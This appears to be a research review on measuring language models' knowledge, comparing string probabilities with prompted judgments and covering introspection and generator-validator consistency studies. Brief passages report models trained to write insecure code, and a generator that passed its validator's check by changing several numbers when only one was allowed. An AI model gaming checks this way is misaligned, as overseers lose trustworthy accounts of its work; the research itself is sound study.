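The evidence that the models encode the newer facts is weaker than the 61% to 81% figures suggest. The minimum score corresponds to an average probability of about 0.05 per token, so a three-token name could qualify with a total probability of only 1 in 8,000. The date also shifted some comparisons in the wrong direction. In 2.4% of all 8,746 cases, it switched the smallest model's preference from the older to the newer name. But the share of cases favouring the newer name rose by only 0.5 points, so about 1.9% must have switched the other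 way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures are 7.3% and 2.8%. Many of the smallest model's selected cases may therefore be chance fluctuations, while the evidence for Llama is stronger.

### The case for scoring and the reply to it

Scoring has practical advantages. Raimondi and colleagues note that a program may fail to extract a correct answer from a conversational reply, whereas scoring requires no extraction. Scoring also involves no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same result. It still gives a result when a base model doesn't answer in its own words, which happened often with most of Hossain and colleagues' models.

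Some evidence suggests that scoring is also less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave Llama 3.1 8B different personas and tested it on MMLU questions. The average standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.013 with scoring and 0.020 with generation. This seems to conflict with the results of Ahnert and colleagues, but they reordered the options, which exposes any bias towards a particular letter, while changing the persona leaves the letters alone. Stability alone doesn't make a method good, since a method that always selected C would be perfectly stable.

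The main objection to scoring is that it can measure a choice the model never faces in use, since people usually ask an assistant questions without supplying possible answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests measure the ability to tell answers apart, and that a model can exploit shortcuts in the options without being able to produce the answer. The paper instead has the model answer from the question alone and checks whether the result matches a reference answer. The results agreed closely with human grading, much more closely than multiple-choice results did.

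The objection is weaker when the application itself offers a fixed choice. A program that sorts messages into spam and not spam can compare the probabilities of those two labels, and an evaluation that does the same measures the actual task. The objection is stronger when researchers want to predict open-ended behaviour. For example, an alignment test may offer a model two actions, but a model that writes freely may choose neither.

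Mixing the methods can also distort comparisons between models. Raimondi and colleagues scored candidate answers for open models, but had to use written answers for closed ones because they couldn't access those models' probabilities. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, reached 89.4%, and the best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 90.9%. Only the closed models could lose credit for a reply in the wrong format, so the 1.5-point gap is weak evidence about which model is better at maths.

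## Asking a model to judge text instead of measuring its probabilities

A user can ask a chat assistant whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is good English. The answer is a metalinguistic judgment, a judgment about a piece of text. In early comparisons, such judgments were usually less accurate than string probabilities, but with some recent models they are much more accurate.

### What a question adds to the task

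To answer, a model has to understand the question, apply what it has learned to the quoted sentence, and turn the result into an answer token. It can fail at any of these steps even if it has learned the grammar.

A prompt asking whether a sentence is grammatical can be ambiguous even for a model trained on many uses of the word "grammatical". BLiMP's sentences are generated from templates, and some of the grammatical ones make no sense. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) warns that asking about grammar may not be enough to make a model ignore whether a sentence makes sense.

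Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found that models can classify adjectives correctly but fail to apply the distinction when choosing a sentence. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but rarely "the asleep cat". They are also less likely to put invented adjectives of this kind, such as "asneld", before the noun than other invented adjectives, such as "blelming". When asked directly, models could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. But when GPT-5.4 had to choose between the two patterns, it put the adjective before the noun for 75% of the adjectives like "asneld" and 65% of the others, the reverse of the human tendency. With real adjectives, it did so for 22.5% of those like "asleep" and 95% of the others.

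*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines the last step, in which a model turns its judgment into an answer token. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. The prompts also varied whether "yes" or "no" was listed first. A model with a settled view should change its answer when the question changes from approving to opposing.

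With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often changed its verdict on a course of action depending on whether endorsing it meant answering "yes" or "no". With "yes" printed first, the model was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the action when that meant answering "yes". Huang's figures imply a gap of 49 points with "no" printed first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the model's bias toward "no", and half the difference between them, 21 points, is its bias toward whichever word comes last.

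GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias toward "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels, the model favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. To avoid these effects, Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, which another model classified. The results agreed well with ratings on a numerical scale (median correlation 0.87).

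Grammar questions use the same "yes" and "no" answers, so similar biases could distort the results, in a direction that is hard to predict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models and found that turning neutral A/B questions in English into yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

### The first comparisons

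Hu and Levy tested three versions of Flan-T5, a family of small post-trained models, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The first of their four tasks was to predict the last word of a sentence. The second was to choose between two possible endings, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The third was to judge single sentences as good or bad English, and the fourth was to pick the better of two sentences.

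For each task, they measured probabilities directly and also used three kinds of prompt: a simple question, an instruction to a writing assistant, and a longer question that put more text between the quoted words and the answer. Direct measurement was almost always the most accurate. The exceptions were in the two tasks about words. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when it received an instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the longer question. The two GPT-3.5 models also did relatively well with the longer question when they chose between two words.

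Hu and Levy found another exception in a small test in Chinese. A GPT-3.5 model judged pairs of sentences correctly about 60% of the time by string probability and about 80% of the time when prompted. The prompts included other Chinese text before the sentence, while string probabilities were measured on the sentence alone. Hu and Levy suggested that the extra text helped the model, which OpenAI had optimized for English.

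They also checked whether direct and prompted measurements agreed on the strength of each preference. For each pair of sentences, they compared the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities with the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Across all four tasks, the correlation between direct and prompted measurements generally fell as the task moved away from word prediction and as the prompt put more text before the answer.

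Judgments can be accurate even if they correlate poorly with differences in string scores. A perfect judge would pick the good sentence with near certainty in every pair, but the difference in string scores would still vary with the rarity of each error, so the correlation could be close to zero. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence that these models judged text poorly. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure under prompting can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge in question.

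Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, made a similar comparison for plausibility. Their hardest pairs swapped two people's roles, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They tested base and post-trained versions of three seven-billion-parameter models. String scores were higher for the plausible sentence in 71% to 82% of these pairs and in at least 91% of the pairs in two easier sets. People judged 95% of the hardest pairs correctly.

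With two of the models, Falcon and MPT, every prompt gave results at chance level. The third, Mistral, was less consistent:

| Readout, hardest pairs | Mistral, base | Mistral, post-trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| String score | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Forced choice | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes/no | 14% | 46% | 25% |

In the yes/no row, a pair counts as correct only if the model accepts the plausible sentence and rejects the other one, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores zero. After post-training, forced choice beat string scores by 11 points, partly because the string scores had become worse. But when the same model rated sentences or answered yes/no questions, it did worse than its string scores.

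String scores can also depend on which part of the text researchers measure. "The girl had a little beak" makes sense after a sentence saying that the girl dressed up as a canary, but not after one saying only that she was cute. Kauf and colleagues found that models gave the word "beak" a higher probability in the sensible context for 90% to 99% of such items. But they gave the whole sentence, which in this example goes on to mention a bright yellow tail, a higher probability in that context for only 76% to 84%. The models adjusted quickly after the surprising word, and the rest of the sentence was sometimes more probable in the wrong context.

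### Forced choice and emphasis

Pasternak tested whether models can identify which word to emphasize. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both sentences are acceptable alone, so a model has to use the context to pick the better one. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs by hand, covering six uses of emphasis, including with "only" and "too". He marked the emphasis in each pair in eight common ways, such as capitals, bold and italics, which made 2,256 pairs.

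He tested 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. String probabilities were better than chance in every model, and in the smaller models they were more accurate than either kind of prompt. Forced choice was generally more accurate in larger models.

Each prompt had two wordings, so there were 34 comparisons between forced choice and string probabilities. Forced choice did significantly better in five of them, by a small margin in one with Qwen3.5 27B and by wide margins in four with Gemma 4 models of 12 to 31 billion parameters. The Gemma 4 margins were much larger than the slight advantage for prompting that Song, Hu and Mahowald reported in 2025. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, with 95.3% on one wording and 91.7% on the other, and it did better with forced choice for all six uses of emphasis.

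Pasternak also ran every pair without its context, to check whether models could answer from the sentences alone. A model might guess correctly, for example, because emphasis on a noun is usually more natural than emphasis on "the". Larger models did slightly better than chance without the context, so the pairs contain some clues. Accuracy with the context was much higher, though, so the clues can't explain most of the success.

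His explanation for the wins is that post-trained models rarely add emphasis unless asked. A string score measures how likely the model is to write the sentence, so the rarity of the marks distorts the comparison. A forced choice avoids this because the marks are already in the prompt and the model only has to write "A" or "B". The prompt also shows the two sentences side by side, which makes it clearer what the question is about.

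If this is right, marks that are even less natural should reduce the accuracy of string probabilities more than that of forced choice. Pasternak tested this by repeating the experiment with ten made-up random marks, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". String probabilities were still better than chance in all 17 models, so what the models had learned about emphasis wasn't limited to familiar marks. But forced choice lost less accuracy than string probabilities in nearly every model, and it was now significantly better in twelve comparisons, up from five.

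Accuracy based on string probabilities started higher in many models, so it often had more room to drop. A statistical analysis that accounted for starting accuracy still found a smaller loss for forced choice. The loss was also smaller in four of the five cases where forced choice started ahead.

### Whether unlikely marks explain the gap

Both sentences in a pair contain the same unlikely marks, so the marks make string scores less accurate only if they lower one sentence's probability more than the other's.

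Suppose a model is four times as likely to emphasize "book" as "senator" without context. The question about Phil then triples the odds of "senator" relative to "book". The model has used the context correctly, but its string score still favors the wrong sentence by 4 to 3. A model that has seen few examples of a mark may be more prone to such accidental preferences.

Subtracting the scores without context, as in the mutual-information correction of Holtzman and colleagues, would remove this effect. In the example, only the factor of three would remain, and it favors the correct sentence. Pasternak already had these scores from his control items but used them only to look for clues in the pairs. If forced choice still did better after this correction, accidental preferences for certain positions couldn't be the main cause.

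Bonial and colleagues show that checking only which string scores higher can miss differences in the size of the preference. With real adjectives, Qwen3-32B gave the longer pattern a higher string score in every pair. It ranked "the cat that was asleep" above "the asleep cat", but also "the cat that was sleeping" above "the sleeping cat". Counting which pattern scored higher therefore showed no difference between the two kinds of adjective, but the penalty for the shorter pattern was 2.81 nats larger for words like "asleep", a factor of about 17.

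Another possibility is that post-training made Gemma 4's string scores worse in general. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) provides evidence for this. It rebuilds all 67 of BLiMP's sentence types with common, rare and very rare words, and tests seven base models and three post-trained ones. It uses plain string scores, yes/no questions, and a method from Ide and colleagues that scores each sentence after the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." The table shows accuracy averaged over the three levels of word frequency.

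| Model | String score | String score after the statement | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

Post-training made Gemma 4 31B better at answering questions about grammar but much worse when measured by string scores. Its string scores were almost as bad on sentences with common words and no emphasis marks (59.1%), so neither rare words nor emphasis marks can be the cause. The other two models changed much less.

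Pasternak tested only post-trained models, and his widest gaps were all in Gemma 4. Part of the apparent effect of emphasis marks may therefore come from a general fault in how Gemma 4 models score strings. This fault may be smaller in his experiment than in White and Arase's, because he placed each sentence in the assistant's turn of a conversation, while they scored sentences on their own. Testing the base versions of Gemma 4 on the emphasis pairs would help separate the two explanations.

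Both experiments used the same models, so a general fault in the models doesn't explain why invented marks hurt string scores more than forced choice. The invented marks made the text less likely, but they also made its meaning less clear. Nothing in the context indicates that "$:#" marks emphasis. In a forced choice, the model sees two sentences that differ only in the position of the mark, which is a strong hint about its purpose. A string score is computed from one sentence at a time, without that hint. Explaining the marks before measuring string probabilities would show how much of the difference comes from their unclear meaning.

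### Rare words

Rare words also make text less likely, but they usually don't change the grammatical contrast between two sentences. The rarest words in White and Arase's test occur about once in 6 million to 63 million words of English. In one pair with less rare words, the grammatical sentence is "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" and the ungrammatical one is "All fitters are toiled by most laymen".

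The base models' average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, or a factor of about 13 in probability. Yet the accuracy of string scores fell by an average of only 1.5 points between the common and the very rare set. Yes/no accuracy fell by 2.8 points in the six base models that could handle the format. Yes/no judgments were no more robust to rare words than string scores, which suggests that reading an unusual sentence in the prompt isn't enough to protect a model's judgment of it. Forced choice might have done better, but White and Arase didn't test it.

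The averages combine sentence types with very different results. For pairs that test whether a verb can appear without an object, yes/no accuracy fell from 87.0% with common words to 72.6% with very rare ones. String-score accuracy was already low with common words and fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. The pattern reversed on one type of sentence with omitted words, where the string-score accuracy of the base Gemma 4 31B fell from 60.9% to 37.5% while its yes/no accuracy stayed at about 92%.

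Some of the decline occurs because sentences with rare words are harder to judge, even for people. Three native English speakers judged 720 of the pairs. For the types on which models got worse, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with very rare ones, often because the speakers didn't know the words. The models' yes/no decline on these types was 4.2 points on the pairs for which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, compared with 6.7 points before the other pairs were removed.

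### One sentence at a time or both together

Hu and Levy found that every model that did better than chance judged sentences more accurately in pairs than one at a time. Forced choice also generally worked better than yes/no questions in Pasternak's tests, especially in larger models. His yes/no results with invented marks were close to chance.

Ide and colleagues found the opposite on BLiMP and a similar Chinese benchmark. On BLiMP, the post-trained Llama 3 70B scored 88.9% with yes/no questions, 81.9% with forced choice and 77.1% with string probabilities. People scored 88.6%. Yes/no questions gave higher accuracy than forced choice in every case except the base Llama 3 on BLiMP.

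The rules for yes/no questions don't explain why Ide and colleagues disagree with Pasternak. Ide and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" and pick the sentence with the higher result. This always gives the same verdict as Pasternak's comparison of products, because both rules count a pair as correct exactly when

P(Yes | good) / P(No | good) > P(Yes | bad) / P(No | bad)

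If a model's tendency to answer "Yes" multiplies both ratios by the same factor, the factor cancels out when the ratios are compared. It doesn't cancel under Hu and Levy's rule, which requires "No" to be more probable than "Yes" on the bad sentence. Some of the advantage they found for forced choice may therefore come from their stricter rule for yes/no questions.

The two studies use different rules for forced choice. Suppose a model favors the good sentence by 2 to 1 but also favors the answer "A" by 5 to 1. The odds are then 10 to 1 for the right answer when the good sentence is A, and 2.5 to 1 for the wrong answer when it is B. Pasternak runs both orders and combines them, so the preference for "A" cancels out and the model gets every such pair right. Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order, so the model would get only about half of them right. They found that a preference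 for one letter was partly responsible for their low forced-choice scores.

The kind of question probably matters too. "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" contains an error that a model can find without seeing the correct version. But neither sentence about Phil and the senator contains an error, so a model could reasonably call both acceptable. Seeing them together shows that the question is about emphasis. Forced choice may therefore help most when the difference between two sentences is hard to notice in either one alone. Pasternak also acknowledges that better prompts might improve his yes/no results.

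Judgments and string scores also tend to fail on different sentences. Ide and colleagues found that yes/no questions were better at detecting subject-verb agreement errors, while string scores computed after their introductory statement were better for omitted words and quantifiers such as "all". When they combined both methods by voting, Qwen2 reached 90.2% on BLiMP, higher than with either method alone. This fits Pasternak's proposal that string scores test a model's language production and judgments test its comprehension, but two imperfect measures of the same knowledge could also complement each other this way.

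## Whether a model's judgments report its own probabilities

A model's judgment of a sentence is accurate if it matches English grammar, and it agrees with the model's scores if it favors the sentence with the higher string probability. For example, a model may correctly call "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" good English and also give that sentence a higher string probability than the version with "is". Neither fact shows that the probability helped produce the judgment. The claim that the model has access to its scores goes further, because it implies that changing the probabilities would change the judgment. Researchers usually call such access introspection, though they define it in different ways.

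If a model mistakenly gives the "is" sentence the higher probability, its judgment cannot both match its probabilities and be right about English.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two models trained on similar text will agree with each other about most sentences. Suppose model A's judgments pick the right sentence in 90% of pairs, model B's string scores do the same, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although A has no access to B's scores. If A's judgments also agree with A's own scores on 82% of pairs, that agreement is no evidence that A has access to its own scores.

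Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated sets of answers would reach, given how often each picks the grammatical sentence. Here it is 82%, so an observed agreement of 86.5% gives a kappa of (0.865 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.25. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means perfect agreement.

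Even a high kappa wouldn't show that a model has access to its own probabilities, because the same sentences can be difficult for different models. A construction that is rare in one model's training text is probably rare in another's, so their errors will often coincide.

### The same-model test

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore asked whether A's judgments predict A's own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model B. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, they computed a preference from string probabilities and another from prompts:

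ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

ΔMeta = ½ [ log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂) ]

Prompt p₁ lists S₁ first and p₂ lists S₂ first, so a bias toward "1" cancels out. In the invented example from the start of this report, the "are" sentence has a ΔDirect of 0.92 and a ΔMeta of −0.14, so the two preferences are opposite.

Song and colleagues used eight prompts for grammar. Five showed both sentences, and three asked about one sentence at a time. Some asked which sentence was grammatical, and others asked which one the model was more likely to produce. Only the second question is about the model's probabilities, but the main analysis averaged over all the prompts, which could hide a difference between the two kinds.

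They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. The OLMo models included nearly identical ones trained on the same data in a different order. The grammar items were 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The main analysis used the 294 pairs that remained after excluding those on which more than 95% of the models gave the same answer, because such pairs do little to distinguish models.

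A second experiment tested word prediction with four sets of 1,000 items. Each item had two possible last words of similar frequency. Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two contained nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where neither ending is correct, so the two methods can't agree just because both are right.

For every pair of models A and B, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect. They measured how similar A and B were by correlating the two models' ΔDirect values, and also by sorting the pairs into categories: a model paired with itself, near-twins, base and post-trained versions of one model, members of the same family, and unrelated models.

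### What the test found

Accuracy was high with both methods, but kappa between them was only about 0.25. A difference in accuracy alone can keep kappa low. For example, if one method is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, kappa can't exceed 0.35. On the 294 grammar pairs, the correlation between judgments and scores never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

The OLMo models provide the closest comparison. The table gives average correlations for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The "other" column includes near-twins and pairs of different sizes.

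| Items | A's judgments and another OLMo model's scores | A's judgments and A's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wikipedia | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| News | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nonsense | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Random words | 0.18 | 0.19 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across all 21 models, model A's judgments predicted model B's scores better when the two models' scores were more similar. Song and colleagues expected that if models had access to their own probabilities, a model's judgments would predict its own scores better than this similarity alone would explain. Instead, after accounting for similarity, correlations were 0.04 to 0.09 higher when A and B were unrelated or from the same family than when they were the same model.

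They concluded that the knowledge models use to answer questions about language is separate from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities. Pasternak replies that, even if this is right, it doesn't make string probability the only true measure of what a model knows about language.

The test can also miss some forms of access. If model A's judgments are a noisy reading of its own scores, with a correlation of 0.36, their correlation with another model B's scores will be 0.36 times the similarity between A and B. That gives 0.32 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.18 for 0.5. A's correlation with its own scores fits the same rule, since its similarity to itself is 1. A regression that accounts for similarity will therefore find no extra same-model advantage, even though access explains all the agreement. Comparing very similar models doesn't solve this problem, because at a similarity of 0.95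 the expected difference in correlation is only 0.02.

The stronger evidence against access is that other models' scores predicted a model's judgments better than this rule implies, which suggests that judgments draw on knowledge the models share. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, however, the difference from the rule was significant only for the Wikipedia items. A more sensitive test would be to check, item by item, whether model A's scores help predict its judgments once model B's scores are known.

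Song and colleagues also acknowledge that, despite their null result, larger or closed models might have access to their own probabilities that these open models lack.

### Models trained to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported positive results with models trained to predict properties of their own replies to prompts. For example, the researchers asked a model for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked the answer against its actual reply.

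"Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" compared a model trained on questions about its own behavior with a second model trained on the same number of questions about the first. If the examples were the only source of information, the first model should have no consistent advantage. But on new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the results.

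The trained models could also estimate how often they would give each answer under random sampling, even though their training examples contained only their most likely answers. On one task with animal names, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behavior. Training on another model's behavior reduced the error only to 21.3.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where the old and new behavior differed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is closer to a causal test than a correlation is, because changing the model's behavior also changed its predictions.

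The ability was narrow. Models couldn't predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or to questions such as "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy, against 76.5% for GPT-4o).

Song and colleagues object that these models needed special training and that the comparison didn't control for similarity. Llama resembles itself more than it resembles GPT-4o, so a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

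Even if a near-twin of Llama predicted Llama's behavior well, the result would be hard to interpret. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself by computing its likely reply internally and then working out the requested property of that reply. A near-twin could do this with its own reply and usually get the right answer for Llama too. Its success would show that a model can predict Llama without access to Llama, but not that Llama lacks access to itself.

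Lindsey (2026) takes a position between the two in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He attributes models' advantage in predicting themselves to privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But he calls this self-modeling and reserves "introspection" for access to a model's current internal states.

### Reports of trained tendencies

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) tested whether models could describe tendencies they had acquired in training. According to Lindsey, models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries. Models trained to write insecure code could also say that their code was insecure.

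Song and colleagues suggest that earlier training text may have linked insecure code with people's statements about writing dangerous code. If so, the model could have learned the description along with the behavior, without examining itself.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes this explanation less likely in at least one setting. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, even though earlier text wouldn't have described these random weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may still come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. These experiments also concern tendencies over many decisions, so they don't show that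 a model can report the probability of a particular sentence.

### Newer tests with outputs as the ground truth

Studies from 2026 have compared models' self-reports with what they write, and the results conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as predicting the word at a given position in a model's future reply. Without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behavior than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. But those other models came from different families, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanations from a similar model would have helped as much.

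In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an own-model advantage when compared with each other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behavior and found no own-model advantage. Binder and colleagues also found no such advantage on similar questions about hints. Predicting the effect of an edit may require a model to simulate two replies and compare them, which is harder than working out one letter of one short reply.

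Zeng and colleagues also give an example of a model misjudging its own output distribution. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of five sampled solutions did. If the estimate were correct, at most one solution in a set of five would call a listed function in about 1 of every 5,200 sets.

Information about past behavior can improve such predictions, but another model can also use it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw a record of their own behavior made predictions that correlated 0.19 with their later behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted those models' behavior from the same records, the correlation was 0.28.

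Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this kind of inference to reading a thermometer to find out whether you have a fever. They count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their test, four models could not tell whether a sentence had been generated at a high or low sampling temperature, and did no better with their own sentences than with other models'. This result is weak evidence about whether models can access their own probabilities, because the sampling program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores.

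### Looking for the causal link

A model can contain information about its probabilities without using it in its answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's internal activity represents the entropy of its next-token distribution. A judgment would report that entropy only if this activity influenced the answer.

Lindsey found evidence of a link between models' judgments and their own probabilities in a different task. Some Claude models could distinguish their own replies from words that someone else had inserted into their turn. His experiments suggest that they did this partly by comparing the inserted words with their earlier internal predictions. The ability was unreliable in most of his experiments, and recognizing an unexpected word is a much simpler task than comparing the probabilities of two sentences.

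Singh and colleagues show why even accurate reports of internal activity need further checks. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the task didn't require access to the activations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers often can't establish introspection, and looks for evidence inside the model that the state and the report share a cause. For grammar, researchers could alter the internal activity that determines a sentence's probability and check whether the model's judgment changes with it. They would also need to leave the model's other knowledge of grammar intact, since changing that could alter both the probability and the judgment even if the judgment doesn't draw on the probability.

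## When a model rejects the answers it generates

A model can also evaluate its own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls a model the generator when it produces an answer and the validator when it evaluates whether an answer is correct. A model has generator-validator consistency on a question if, as validator, it accepts the answer it gave as generator.

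### Ruling out a validator that always says yes

A validator that says "Yes" to every answer would be perfectly consistent under this definition. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways. In some tasks, they ask the generator for either a correct or an incorrect answer, chosen at random. The validator must accept answers written as correct and reject answers written as incorrect. In other tasks, the validator sees two options in random order and must pick the one that matches what the generator was meant to do. A validator that always gives the same reply scores about 50% under either design.

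The study used six tasks. In two of them, the generator had to give either a correct or an incorrect answer when it added or otherwise calculated with numbers of up to five digits, or when it changed one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total. In a third, it had to write a harmless or a harmful reply to a harmful question. In the other three, the validator chose between two options for trivia questions, for sentences rewritten in a given style, and for texts written in the voice of a persona whose views conflicted with the assignment.

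| Model (2023) | Trivia | Style | Personas | Arithmetic | Equations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 92.6% | 79.6% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 79.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.9% | 85.7% | 68.0% | 84.4% | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 52.0% | 75.6% | 62.0% | 75.8% |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9% | 74.6% | 49.0% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 61.5% |

The table leaves out harmful questions because the GPT models gave the same stock reply to all of them. Alpaca-30B scored 51.6% on that task, which lowers its average to the 59.9% that Li and colleagues report. GPT-4's average combines near-perfect consistency on trivia and style with a result close to chance on personas.

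### Why consistency differs from accuracy

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B to be more consistent. They collected its answers and verdicts, trained it only on the pairs that agreed, and repeated the process. Consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. (The starting point of 65.1% was higher than the earlier 59.9% mainly because the model now reasoned step by step on the two mathematical tasks.) Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left consistency at 63.4%.

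A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose a generator answers 70% of questions correctly. A validator that accepts the correct answers and rejects the wrong ones agrees with the generator 70% of the time. A validator that accepts every answer agrees 100% of the time, so it gets a higher consistency score even though it catches no errors.

In this experiment, accuracy mostly improved too. After two rounds, the generator's average score across the six tasks rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and the validator's from 0.80 to 0.88. But in the third round, the generator's accuracy on equations fell from 62.5% to 47.5%, while consistency on that task stayed at 97%. One possible reason is that the validator only checked whether the new equation was true, so the generator could pass the check by changing several numbers, even though the task required changing exactly one.

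### The Generative AI Paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose that models can learn to produce expert-like text without a matching ability to understand it, whereas people usually need to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each dataset had one version that required writing an answer, which raters then judged, and another that required picking the right answer from a list.

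On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. Both models did so on 7. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of an article, it was right every time if the other summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

These failures aren't self-contradictions, because the correct options came from the datasets. In a second test, the models answered questions about text they had written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. Both models often made such errors. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately, but West and colleagues assumed, and didn't test, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost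 perfectly.

The paradox is a claim about how models compare with people. It doesn't imply that models are worse at judging answers than at writing them, and on factual questions they usually score higher at judging.

### Scores on newer models

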